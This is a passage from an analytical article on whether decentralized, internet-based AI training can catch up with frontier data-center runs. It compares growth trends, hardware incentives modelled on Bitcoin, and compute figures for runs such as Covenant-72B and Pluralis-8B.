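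Bitcoin and Ethereum show that paying contributors in cryptocurrency can bring hardware together on an enormous scale when investors want the currency. The best example in AI training is Covenant-72B, but only around 17 servers contributed to its average round, or about 135 B200s by our calculation. None of the contributed hardware was gaming cards, because the rules required data-center hardware.

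Rewards may also favor such hardware when the rules don't require it. A network that pays for results attracts the machines that produce them most cheaply, which is why Bitcoin miners use specialized chips. By the end of the Pluralis-8B run, the most common contributed card had become the L40S, which is made for data centers. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of decentralized training, still lists the pricing of contributed resources as a problem for future research.

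### Whether internet training is catching up

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025. That is about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long. It uses Folding@home and Bitcoin as low and high estimates of what a network could gather, and concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If runs also lasted longer, they could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as the runs of 2025. Epoch says this leaves room for three to six more years of rapid growth, but at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years (our calculation). By Epoch's figures, growth would therefore have to slow before internet runs caught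 up.

A larger supply of chips exists in theory, but none of them are gaming cards. Epoch AI counts AI chips worldwide equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centers each hold less than 2% of that total, and some of the remaining chips sit idle for long periods. Epoch AI thinks a decentralized project could obtain only a fraction of the supply.

The opposite view comes mainly from companies that build decentralized networks. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, published by Pluralis, Long (2024) accepts that volunteers alone won't be enough. He puts Folding@home's peak at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about a three-hundredth of the rated speed of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But he argues that paid networks can grow much larger. Bitcoin mining drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as Meta's H100s would at full power.

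Long also answers the objection that nobody would join a network until it could train a frontier model. He says smaller networks can earn money from narrower models, such as image generators for one field or speech recognition tuned to one voice, and grow from there. He thinks cost matters less than quality, because users switch easily to the best model, and its developer can spread the extra training cost over many people. If a paid network could gather more compute than any company, it could train the best model even with inefficient hardware.

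That argument depends on the network becoming larger than the companies' data centers, and the comparison with Bitcoin has weakened since 2024. If the 15.7 million H100-equivalents were all H100s, the chips alone would draw about 11 gigawatts by our calculation, no longer far below Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts. Power is also a poor measure of training capacity, because Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models and an H100 does almost four times as much arithmetic per watt as an RTX 4090. Gaming cards can't make the network larger than the companies' data centers if all the suitable ones together deliver a sixth of what one Microsoft site does.

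The plan to grow through smaller models is harder to judge. Dong and colleagues found in 2025 that community projects had not yet produced a model that matched the leading open models in size and performance. Covenant-72B has since roughly matched open models from 2023, which is progress, but few customers would probably pay for a model at that level in 2026.

The 2026 runs fell well short of the 20-fold trend. The table compares the largest finished internet pretraining runs with the largest frontier runs with public estimates. We calculated the gap ourselves.

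| | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest internet run | Consilience 40B, 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Largest known frontier run | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 FLOP |
| Gap | 1,700-fold | about 2,000-fold |

The record for compute used in an internet training run rose by a factor of 1.7 in the past year, and the gap to the frontier didn't shrink. Growth of 20-fold would have brought the record to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One year is a short test, because records come in jumps and a single large project could restore the trend. But growth has also been slow since INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, so the record has risen only about 2.8-fold a year (our calculation).

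A training run of 10^25 FLOP over the internet would need 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B. If the compute used in such runs grew 20-fold a year, one of this size would finish around the end of 2027. At 2.8-fold a year, it would finish around the end of 2029 (our calculation). By then, frontier runs would be larger, and the internet run would most likely use data-center GPUs.

Runs open to consumer cards seem to be growing faster. Pluralis-8B used about 16 times as much compute as Node0 had nine months earlier, but most of that compute came from other hardware. By our calculation, the RTX 4090s and 5090s in Pluralis-8B supplied less than three times as much compute as all of Node0's cards together.
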